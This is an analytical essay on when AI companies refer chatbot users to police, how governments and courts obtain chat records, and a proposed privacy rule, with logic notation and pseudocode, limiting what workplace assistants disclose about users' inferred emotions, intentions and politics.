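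O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account today is less informative than it sounds, because she wrote it after the public knew what the account's owner had done. Judging the new test requires knowing how many other accounts with similar conversations it would refer to the police, and what became of their owners. The review that Solomon requested could supply the number of accounts if OpenAI carried it out and published the results.

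### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter of the year. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

The 200 referrals are few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, roughly one per million users or fewer. That suggests OpenAI does not report everyone who writes something violent, but it doesn't show whether the company referred the right people. The figure would be the same if 150 of the 200 had real plans, in which case the referrals may have saved many lives, or if only five did, in which case the police investigated about 195 people over words alone.

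*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI's post does not give the countries or agencies that received the referrals, the share that concerned threats to specific people, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. The post also omits the number of conversations or users the referrals came from. It would also help to know how many cases staff investigated and then dropped, and how many attacks came from users OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

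OpenAI offered two news reports as evidence that the referrals help. One, from a local television station, covered a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police allege that in two months of chats he described how he would murder his son, who was eight, and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If those dates are right, police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began.

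The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies protects some of the user's privacy, but investigators then can't tell whether the farmer raised the subject of killing or was answering a question from the chatbot.

OpenAI publishes much fuller figures about requests from governments. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's (2026) rules for officials let it respond without a court order or other legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

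OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter. The company's own referrals in the third quarter were almost three times that quarterly average. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and a referral may not include a whole conversation. Still, OpenAI's staff may now start more of these disclosures than governments do, and the public knows much less about the ones staff start.

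Public information about these referrals may improve. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It has committed to include "relevant data", but Rijo points out that it has not said which data. A count of referrals by country and outcome would answer many of the questions above without identifying anyone.

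The same post describes measures that affect only the user. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not define the warning signs. A mistaken pause does far less harm than a mistaken arrest, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a pause. But the Tumbler Ridge case is a reminder that someone who loses an account can go on planning elsewhere.

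### What six companies disclose

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues compared the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI with eight criteria for a justified police referral. They based most of the criteria on the emergency exceptions in US health privacy and communications law and on California's rules for psychotherapists, all of which let people break confidentiality to prevent harm. They added some of their own, such as human review.

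Each criterion is "required," "presumptive" or "recommended." A referral must meet every required condition to be justified. It can go ahead without meeting a presumptive condition only under a narrow exception the company has published in advance. Recommended conditions give users extra protection.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
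| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A person decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts matter | Required | Only OpenAI says that a person decides, and no company publishes the deciding facts |
| Police receive only cases of risk to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI says so |
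| Company passes on only the information needed | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit on the amount |
| State separately controls use of the conversation for punishment | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is up to the state |
| Company explains the process in advance and tells the user after a referral | First part required, second recommended | Only OpenAI explains both its procedure and its criteria, and no company promises to tell the user |

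The narrow exception covers a user who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but has not set a date or place. Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral to the police if a human reviewer confirmed from the context that the user intended to attack and realistically could. They would not refer someone who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of means or preparation. If a user threatens to kill his family and then himself, they would tell the police about the danger to the family and refer the suicide risk to a crisis service.

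The Florida referral looks justified by these criteria. The woman threatened serious harm to an identifiable place, said it was imminent and mentioned a gun, and a person reviewed her messages. The June 2025 decision is harder to assess, because much depends on what Van Rootselaar had written by then. If reviewers could already see that she was making ammunition parts, the exception for concrete preparations would probably have applied.

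The researchers analysed 27 documents, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. Three of them independently made eight judgments about each company, 48 in all. They reached the same conclusion on 41 (85%) and settled the other seven by majority. They agreed least often about severity, advance notice and limits on information. All three co-wrote the study and followed the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines are right.

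The lack of notice to users who are referred to the police is the clearest finding and the hardest to excuse. Five of the six companies say they generally tell users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta say that if an emergency delays this notice, they give it later. Companies could do the same when they refer users to the police themselves. Cheon and colleagues accept that a company should wait until the danger has passed before telling the user, and that it may sometimes have to say nothing to protect an investigation.

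If companies publish the facts that decide whether they refer a user to the police, a careful attacker could avoid mentioning them. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish only the types of fact that matter, such as a target or a weapon, and not how the detection system works. Most people could guess that list anyway. Publishing it would mainly help the many users who write about violence without planning any, and who currently can't tell what might get them reported to the police.

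### Which document decides

OpenAI's documents differ on whether it limits referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety. Its April post on community safety mentions only an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The privacy policy it updated in September also allows it to share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. OpenAI doesn't say which document sets the limits for referrals.

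Cheon and colleagues gave priority to whichever document dealt specifically with referrals, a rule they adopted partway through. In their first round, they treated the broad policies as the scope that companies had reserved for referrals, and all three agreed that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals. After changing the rule, they judged seven of the 48 items again, and all three agreed that OpenAI had narrowed its referrals. If the privacy policy takes priority instead, no company limits referrals to risks to life or physical safety. Whichever document takes priority, OpenAI is the only company that says a person decides.

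The April post is probably the better guide to what OpenAI's staff do, because it describes their work in some detail, but the privacy policy shows more clearly what OpenAI allows itself to do. A user deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT has reason to care about both. OpenAI could settle the question by stating in its privacy policy that referrals of conversations follow the narrower criteria.

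Anthropic's documents also leave it unclear which rule governs referrals to the police. Dellinger explains the Florida referral by citing an exception in Anthropic's policy on government requests, which covers emergencies that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". Cheon and colleagues read that exception as applying only when a government has asked for data. They think the referral rested instead on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", or on its consumer terms, which reserve the right to report users at the company's sole discretion. Neither requires the danger to be imminent. The Florida case would probably have met a much stricter rule, so users can't infer from the referral that Anthropic applies one.

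### Punishing a user for the conversation

The police can use a referred conversation to stop an attack, and prosecutors can then use it to convict the user. Cheon and colleagues treat these as separate flows of information that need separate justifications. They propose requiring a judge's approval before the state uses a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime, for example if the user told a chatbot where he had hidden a body.

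The idea comes from an American law that bars prosecutors from using records of drug or alcohol treatment against a patient without a court order or the patient's consent. A judge reviewing a chatbot case could ask whether the company had good grounds for the referral, and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack.

The Florida case is of this type, because the charge concerns the messages themselves. A judge would probably accept the referral and then have to decide how much the new gun mattered. It is also unsettled whether words typed only to an AI count as a threat, because some laws on threats assume that the threat reached another person or that another person could see it. Anthropic's reviewers did read the woman's messages, but she may not have expected anyone to.

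The strongest reason for the extra step is that mistaken referrals are inevitable, and the step would stop some of them from ending in a conviction. A criminal court normally decides whether the defendant broke the law, not whether a company should have handed over the conversation. The police could still act quickly, because they could visit or question a user without the judge's approval.

Prosecutors could object that a threat charge is sometimes the only way to keep a dangerous person in custody before an attack. But a judge could hear urgent cases within a day or two, as courts already do with bail. The comparison with treatment records is also imperfect. The law protecting those records exists so that people with addictions will seek treatment, while most people use chatbots for something else. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this difference and offer the law only as an analogy.

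Companies might also refer more people if they believed that a judge would later correct their mistakes. But much of the harm comes before any conviction. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release, and a review that came only before punishment would not have prevented that.

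## Political leaning and government demands for chat records

Companies say they refer users to the police to prevent violence, and a user's politics can seem relevant to the risk of violence. A user who writes that laboratories should stop testing on animals is expressing an opinion that millions of people share. A user who writes that he was glad to hear activists had burned a laboratory down sympathises with a violent movement, but he hasn't said that he will do anything. A user who writes that she will set fire to the laboratory on Mill Road on Saturday night has stated an intention.

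Someone can sympathise with arsonists for decades without setting a fire, and people also plan violence for reasons unconnected with politics. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes the case of Darren Zhou, who according to police spent months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police then found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. The reasons for reporting him would have been just as strong whichever party he supported.

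### Reasons to report a leaning

Countering extremism is the most serious reason for reporting a user's politics when there is no sign of intent to harm. Some attackers sympathise with a cause long before they plan anything, so an early report might let a youth worker talk to them in time. But very few sympathisers ever attack. If 100,000 people in a country sympathised with a violent movement and 50 of them would go on to hurt somebody, a model that detected sympathy perfectly would still flag 99,950 people who would never hurt anyone. Real models also make mistakes about politics, but a more accurate one wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still be measuring sympathy and not danger.

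A visit from a youth worker isn't an arrest, and many pointless visits might be justified to prevent one attack if the information went no further than the youth worker. But a report to an authority usually leaves a record, and a later government may define extremism more broadly. The assistant can also do some of the youth worker's job itself, by arguing with the user or telling him about groups that help people leave violent movements. He will probably be more willing to have that argument if he doesn't expect the assistant to report him.

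Sympathy matters only once somebody has made a threat. If the woman who named the laboratory and the night has also praised earlier fires, a reviewer can reasonably treat her threat as more credible. Sending money to the arsonists would also go beyond sympathy, because it helps them act.

Researchers and campaigns might want to know users' politics because conversations could reveal a change in public opinion before the polls do, and could include people who never answer pollsters. But research on public opinion needs only totals, and researchers can ask volunteers to donate their chat histories. A list of each user's politics is mainly useful for contacting particular voters or discouraging them from voting. In the EU, where political opinions are special category data, an operator would need a legal exception even to infer each user's politics for the totals.

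An operator may only want to tailor its service, as when a news site wants its assistant to recommend columns a reader will like. The assistant can do this within the conversation, or ask her which columnists she enjoys, without telling the operator what it has concluded about her politics. Tailoring can also serve her badly. If she asks whether a tax cut would pay for itself, she may want to find out whether her party is right, and an answer tailored to her presumed politics won't help her do that.

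None of these arguments justifies reporting a named user's politics. A user can ask the assistant to pass on his political leaning, for example by telling a party's chatbot to sign him up as a volunteer, but in that case he has stated it himself.

### How an authority obtains chat records

An authority could demand a user's conversations and infer the user's politics from them, even if no company ever volunteered that information. In the United States, what the authority can get from OpenAI depends on the kind of demand.

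| Demand | Who has to approve it | What OpenAI may hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often no judge | Account details, such as name, email address and payments |
| Court order | A judge, usually on less evidence than a warrant needs | Account details |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause | Conversations as well |
| Emergency request | The company itself | Data it believes necessary to prevent death or serious injury |

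The police can't compel an answer to an emergency request. Other companies are less clear about what they require. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that xAI's policy mentions a subpoena, court order or warrant without specifying which one xAI requires for conversations. The digital rights group EFF thinks Anthropic could be more precise about this too.

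OpenAI now receives about 11 times as many requests for conversations as it did 18 months earlier.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data. It provided data for both content requests and seven of the others. These numbers are small for services with so many users, but they exclude national security demands, which the companies report separately and only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. The companies also don't break the figures down by type of investigation, so they don't show whether any request concerned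 a user's politics.

Police often get chat records without asking the AI company. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 American court cases over two years, and a defence lawyer told them that in criminal cases the user has often let officers look through the phone. Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 parked cars, agreed to a search, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty.

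### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

A warrant normally names a suspect or an account. A reverse warrant instead requires a company to identify everyone who did a certain thing, such as searching for a particular address. A reverse warrant for an assistant's chat records could cover everyone who asked for directions to a banned demonstration. This would give the authorities a list of probable supporters even if no one had labelled them as supporters.

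The first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT prompts, in 2025, was much narrower. The Department of Homeland Security was investigating child abuse websites and asked OpenAI for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific responses. Gizmodo reports that the department believed it had already identified the suspect. Stanford CIS (2025) considered the warrant properly limited and unlikely to catch the wrong person. But Pfefferkorn notes that a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably find many. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out a general search if the company follows it.

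Pfefferkorn also describes how quickly such searches can spread. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a place at a certain time, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

The Supreme Court considered one of these warrants in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had made Google search the location histories of hundreds of millions of users. The court held, six to three, that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

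The ruling matters for chatbots because under an older rule, the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business such as a bank. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers that litigated the case, explains in *Chatrie v. United States* that the justices declined to apply the doctrine. They considered how sensitive the data was and whether the user had wanted a third party to see it. NACDL argues that AI prompts deserve the same protection. That seems reasonable, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to join a strike wants an answer and isn't trying to share the question with others. But the case wasn't about chatbots. Pfefferkorn, writing before the decision, expected arguments over how it applied to AI, because many lower courts had read the Supreme Court's last major ruling on digital privacy narrowly.

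Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for prompts and replies because they are the contents of electronic communications. Judge Corley's finding in December, in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT weakens this argument. Her order to release the shooter's ChatGPT logs also shows how public a conversation can become. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exceptions are narrow and mainly cover advice on making weapons and some identifying details.

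### Chats as evidence in lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about whether people can keep their AI-assisted legal preparations private. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner had used Claude to write roughly 31 documents, including possible defence strategies, and later shared the contents with his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home, without Anthropic's involvement.

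In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected both protections Heppner claimed. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, but Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the answer on privilege might have been different if they had.

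In Michigan, Judge Anthony Patti refused to make a woman who was representing herself in a lawsuit against the company Gilbarco hand over her ChatGPT material. Patti held that the work product doctrine protected her preparations unless she disclosed them to her opponent or in a way likely to reach her opponent. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI Needs to Abate, Court Rules*, 2026).

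Much of the difference comes from who was doing the legal work. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while the woman in Michigan was in effect her own lawyer. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight rulings in about four months and calls Rakoff's the outlier. In another, *Assini v. Hayward*, the court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the chats of a defendant who had no lawyer. No appeals court had reviewed any of the eight when the law firm wrote. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and object that it would take privilege away from a defendant who used an AI translator.

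Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality could affect people with no lawsuit in mind. He held that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to give data to government authorities. By that reasoning, a company that reserves broad rights to disclose conversations weakens its users' legal position even if it never uses those rights. The "sole discretion" clause in OpenAI's privacy policy could have the same effect.

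The more protective rulings cover preparation for a lawsuit, so they wouldn't help someone who had merely confided in a chatbot. A teenager known as R.K.C. sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the defence lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record. In one, he asked what his father meant by a remark about the settlement money.

### Why a stored inference is riskier

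In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), the European lawyer Theodore Christakis examines how a stored conversation can reach outsiders through a police referral, a government demand, a lawsuit or a data breach. He finds that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory and personalisation, also make its records easier to search, demand and steal. In a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers 20 million conversations, most of them from people with no connection to the dispute.

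Recording an inference about a user's politics adds to the danger. A subpoena generally requires a company to produce records it already has, not to create new ones by analysing its users. If an operator stores "probably supports the opposition" in a database, an official can demand the name of every user with that label. Without the label, the official would have to obtain the conversations and draw the conclusion from them, which is more work and normally requires a warrant.

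The label may also have weaker legal protection than the conversation. OpenAI describes content as the text or files that users enter or receive, and lists names and payment information as examples of non-content data. A label that a company creates for its own use doesn't fit either description well. If a court treated it as an ordinary account record, the police could get it without a warrant. A court might well decide otherwise, since the label reveals what the user talked about, but users can't count on that.

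Deleting labels fully protects users only if the conversations are deleted too, since a second model could produce the labels again from them. The police can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. But a transcript at least lets the reader see how weak the evidence for a label is. An official who reads only "extremist sympathies" can't tell that the label came from a history student's essay.

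Stored inferences occasionally help the user, for example as evidence in a discrimination case. This is a reason to keep reports that somebody has already received, but not to record unused guesses.

Christakis's main technical proposal is a "Sealed Mode", in which the provider cannot read the conversation. Meta launched a version for Meta AI on WhatsApp in May 2026, using hardware designed to prevent the company from accessing chats. A provider that can't read a conversation can't easily refer it to the police, hand it over or lose it to hackers. Christakis accepts that it also can't intervene to prevent harm, so a company offering such a mode could not have made the Florida referral. He makes 19 recommendations to providers, courts, regulators and legislators, and favours adapting existing law over replacing it.

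### Governments that use AI for political screening

American officials have used ChatGPT to screen research grants for a politically disputed subject. Techdirt describes depositions about how two officials, Fox and Cavanaugh, chose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. Fox pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He told it to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters.

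The depositions are good evidence that this screening happened. It is less clear how much ChatGPT's answers mattered, since the officials cancelled nearly every active grant from the Biden administration. They screened project descriptions, not people's private conversations, but an official with users' chats could ask a similar question about each person just as easily.

The evidence about China comes from OpenAI. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help one user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was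 making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, but this is the company's interpretation, and officials may exaggerate their achievements in status reports. The requests described in the two articles involve planning and paperwork, and don't show that AI selected the people to target.

OpenAI could report on this user only because it can examine what people type into ChatGPT. A sealed mode would have protected the official's requests as well.

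## Writing a non-disclosure rule for an assistant

A court can't make an employer hand over a label such as "probably supports the opposition" if the employer's assistant never wrote one. Whether an assistant writes such labels depends on the provider's training and the operator's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed rules on both, but these don't rule out reports that are legal but that hardly any user would want.

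### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026 to explain how Claude should behave and why. The Decoder reports that Claude has to weigh instructions from Anthropic, operators and users. Operators can limit what Claude helps with, such as an employer confining it to questions about leave, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should refuse any operator's request to take part in clearly illegal actions against users, which Anthropic says include unauthorised data collection and privacy violations.

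In the EU, this should stop Claude from sending managers a Friday list of employees who seem burnt out, provided that Claude realises the list is unlawful. In California, the same list would probably be legal if the employer gave notice. Claude would then have to decide whether the list harms users' basic interests. If the employer writes that it wants to lighten people's workloads, Claude has a reason to think the list doesn't harm them.

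Anthropic is stricter about reports Claude might make on its own initiative. For now, it asks Claude to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It accepts that such a report could in principle be right if the misconduct were severe and other options had failed. Under this rule, Claude should not email the police about an employee unprompted. An operator's instruction counts as authorisation, so the rule does not prevent Claude from reporting to a manager when the employer has asked it to.

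### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives every instruction a level of authority in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override root rules. Below them are system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from developers (here, the employer), and then those from users. Some of OpenAI's own default rules are at the user level, so a developer can explicitly override them.

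In that version, OpenAI commits to safeguarding people's privacy in all deployments and says nobody should ever use its models for mass surveillance. Its promise that people can see the important rules behind a model's behaviour covers only its own consumer products. OpenAI encourages business customers to be equally open but does not require it. It gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. Competition may protect people who use shopping assistants, but employees can't switch to a rival HR assistant.

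Under the 2025 version, the model should also offer safety advice and resources if somebody seems to be in imminent danger, even if the user hasn't asked for them. It should not take steps beyond its ordinary interactions to prevent the harm, which would rule out an improvised call to the police.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. It reorganised the document around five values because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes new guidance on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want, and a new default on following relevant social norms. Developers still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI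 sets. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

The default on social norms could help users, since contextual integrity also relies on such norms. But people have not yet settled the norms for conversations with an assistant. A default is also weaker than the hard rules that OpenAI says nobody can override.

### What operators may use the models for

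Usage policies are addressed to customers, not to the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". They also prohibit inferring anyone's emotions at work or in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the AI Act's ban, as the European Commission reads it, this ban also covers typed messages. OpenAI doesn't define the exception, so an employer might argue that spotting burnout is a medical reason, though the word "necessary" should make that argument difficult.

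Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans emotion recognition everywhere, not only at work and in schools, with the same two exceptions. A shop's frustration score could fall under this ban. Anthropic also prohibits customers from tracking people through their communications or associations without consent, and from scoring their social behaviour "without notification or their consent". A customer that uses the model to recommend promotions, shifts or discipline must have a qualified person review the recommendation and tell the worker that AI was involved. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November and tightened the rules on surveillance, according to Goa (2026) in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*.

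Anthropic's explicit ban on sorting people by political opinion or union membership covers only inferences from biometric data. It also exempts analysis that people have agreed to, and it is debatable whether an employee really agrees by ticking a box on her first day. The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* barred tracking or monitoring people without their consent but had no separate clause on emotions.

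Suppose an employer in California announces in its staff handbook that the help assistant will report which employees seem likely to resign. An intention to resign is not an emotion and probably isn't a sensitive attribute. The practice may well be legal, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly prohibits it, though OpenAI could treat it as profiling and Anthropic might decide that a handbook is not consent. But an employee who asked the assistant about her notice period would be dismayed to learn that it had sent her manager a note about it.

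Enforcement leaves another gap because a provider can suspend a customer only after discovering a breach, and by then the manager has read the note. The assistant therefore needs a rule it can apply before it sends anything.

### From five elements to a rule

Under contextual integrity, a non-disclosure rule has to specify the sender, the subject, the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. Here the sender is always the assistant and the subject is always the user, so only the other three are left to decide.

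The rule should cover inferences about emotions, mental health, intentions and political leanings. By default, the assistant keeps these to itself, because users came for help and can't see what it has inferred. It may still use them within the conversation, for example to answer more gently.

Most messages to an operator are harmless and necessary. An HR officer needs the dates of the leave an employee has requested, and engineers need to know when the assistant breaks down. The assistant can therefore pass on what the user stated, but only if the request or the running of the service requires it. For example, it should not put an employee's depression on the leave form just because she mentioned it while booking a day off.

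**Exceptions.** A danger to life can override the default, but only on strong evidence, because almost everyone flagged on weak evidence is harmless. The assistant should therefore act on a plan or action the user has stated, not on a mood, a pattern of bitter questions or a political opinion. OpenAI already prohibits customers from using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime.

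| Situation | Evidence | Who may learn of it | What the assistant may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to kill or seriously injure someone soon | The user states a plan | A trained person the operator has named in advance | The threat in the user's words, and details needed to protect the target |
| A suicide attempt, under way or about to happen | The user states it | The same person, or an emergency service the operator has connected | The user's words, and details needed to reach them |
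| Possible depression, with no stated danger | Any | Anyone the user chooses | The message the user has approved |
| A possible resignation or a political leaning | Any | Anyone the user chooses | The message the user has approved |

**Recipient.** In an emergency, the contact should be somebody who can act on the alert and has no say over the user's pay or promotion, such as an on-duty occupational health nurse rather than the user's manager. This person decides whether to involve the police, as a person does in providers' referral processes. If the operator has named nobody, the assistant can still urge the user to call for help and give the number.

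**Content and notice.** The assistant should send the user's own words, which the recipient can judge, and leave out its diagnosis. It should also tell the user what it is sending and to whom. Telling the user would occasionally be dangerous, for example if it might lead them to carry out an attack sooner. In those cases, the recipient should tell them afterwards.

The resulting rule is short enough to put in front of users:

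1. Do not tell anyone except the user what you have inferred about the user's feelings, mental health, intentions or politics, unless point 3 or 4 allows it. An operator's instruction does not change this.
2. You may pass on what the user has told you if the user's request or the running of the service requires it. Send no more than that.
3. You may send a message that the user has read and agreed to, to the recipient the user agreed to. If the user refuses, do not report the refusal.
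4. If the user states a plan or an act that threatens death or serious injury, and it is under way or likely soon, you may alert the operator's emergency contact. Use the user's words and add only what the contact needs in order to help.
5. Tell the user about any alert under point 4. If that would increase the danger, the contact must tell the user later.
6. Treat a tag, a score, a choice of queue or a silence as a message if somebody could learn from it what point 1 protects.

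"Soon" is deliberately loose. A threat made on Monday about Friday should count, since the contact needs time to do something about it.

In OpenAI's scheme, the rule would have to be at the system or root level, because at the user level the employer it is meant to restrain could override it with one sentence in the system prompt. The system level seems better because OpenAI uses it for rules that vary with the product or the user's age, and a school may need a different emergency contact from a shop. Anthropic could add the rule to the protections that Claude maintains regardless of what operators ask.

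### The rule in logic and in pseudocode

Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum showed in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006) how to write privacy norms in formal logic. They describe a message by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about and the attributes of that person it contains. Each person has a role, such as doctor or patient. A positive norm permits a message if certain conditions hold. For example, a hospital may send patients their own health information. A negative norm adds a condition that the message must meet, such as a psychiatrist's approval before a patient receives psychotherapy notes. A message complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and all the negative ones.

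Their logic can also refer to time. It has operators for "at some point before" and "at some point later", which can express consent that has to come first and notice that has to follow. Barth and colleagues used it to write out parts of American law on health, financial and children's online privacy. In a simplified version of their notation, the draft rule's treatment of an inference of depression would be:

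```
send(assistant, r, m) and contains(m, user, depression)
    implies   r = user
          or  previously agreed(user, m, r)
          or  ( emergency(user) and contact(r)
                and eventually told(user, m) )
```

The word "eventually" suits a notice that may be late but must arrive. Allowing a delay raises a practical question, which Barth and colleagues address, of whether the sender will still be able to meet its later obligations. An assistant often can't reach a user after the chat ends, so the operator has to arrange the later notice before turning alerts on.

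Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a message "contains" information about a user's mental state. A program can easily check whether a database field reads "depression", but not whether "please handle gently" implies it. Barth and colleagues allow for rules by which a recipient works out one attribute from others, such as a postcode from an address, but nobody could list every phrase from which an HR officer might guess that someone is depressed.

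An engineer can divide the work accordingly. In the message format that OpenAI describes, a message can name a recipient, such as a tool. Ordinary software outside the model can therefore stop each outgoing message and check who will receive it, whether the user has agreed, and whether the recipient is the emergency contact. A model has to judge the rest. The whole check might look like this:

```
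may_send(message, recipient):
    if recipient is the user:
        return yes
    if the user has read the message and agreed to this recipient:
        return yes
    if emergency() and recipient is the emergency contact
       and the message has only the user's words
       and what the contact needs in order to help:
        tell the user now, or have the contact do so once it is safe
        return yes
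    if the recipient could learn a protected inference
       from the message or from the fact that it was sent:
        return no
    return yes if the user's request or the running of the service
        requires everything in the message; otherwise return no

emergency():
    return yes if the user has stated a plan or an act
        that threatens death or serious injury
        and is under way or likely soon; otherwise return no
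```

A ticket telling the nurse that an employee may be depressed fails at the fourth test. If the assistant instead shows the employee a message asking the nurse for an appointment, and the employee agrees to it, the message passes at the second test.

### Three difficult instructions

The rule prohibits the assistant from following an operator's instruction to "tag each chat with the user's mood," because each tag reports an emotion and nobody is in danger. In a workplace, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also prohibit this. If the operator only wants to know whether people like the service, it can ask them for a rating when the chat ends.

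The assistant also has to decide what to put in the mood field. If it writes "cheerful" for cheerful users and leaves the field blank for the others, the operator can tell from the blanks who was unhappy. It should enter the same value for everyone, such as "not recorded", and carry out the rest of its instructions normally. It shouldn't invent a neutral mood, because the operator would then rely on false data.

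A reasonable instruction such as "Summarise the call for the manager" could easily lead an assistant to report a user's mental state. Suppose an employee phones a voice assistant to swap her Thursday shift, and her voice shakes when she explains that something has come up at home. A typical summary might read, "Wants Thursday off. Sounded upset and was vague about the reason." This would tell the manager the assistant's guess about her feelings and hint that she was hiding something.

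Under the rule, the summary would be, "Asks to swap Thursday's shift. A colleague has agreed to cover. Needs your approval by Tuesday." The manager can act on this just as well. The operator should label such summaries as covering only requests and actions, so that managers don't take them for a full account of the call. If the manager then asks whether the employee sounded upset, the assistant should answer that it doesn't comment on any employee's mood. If it said "no" about calm employees and declined to answer about the rest, its refusals would reveal who had sounded upset.

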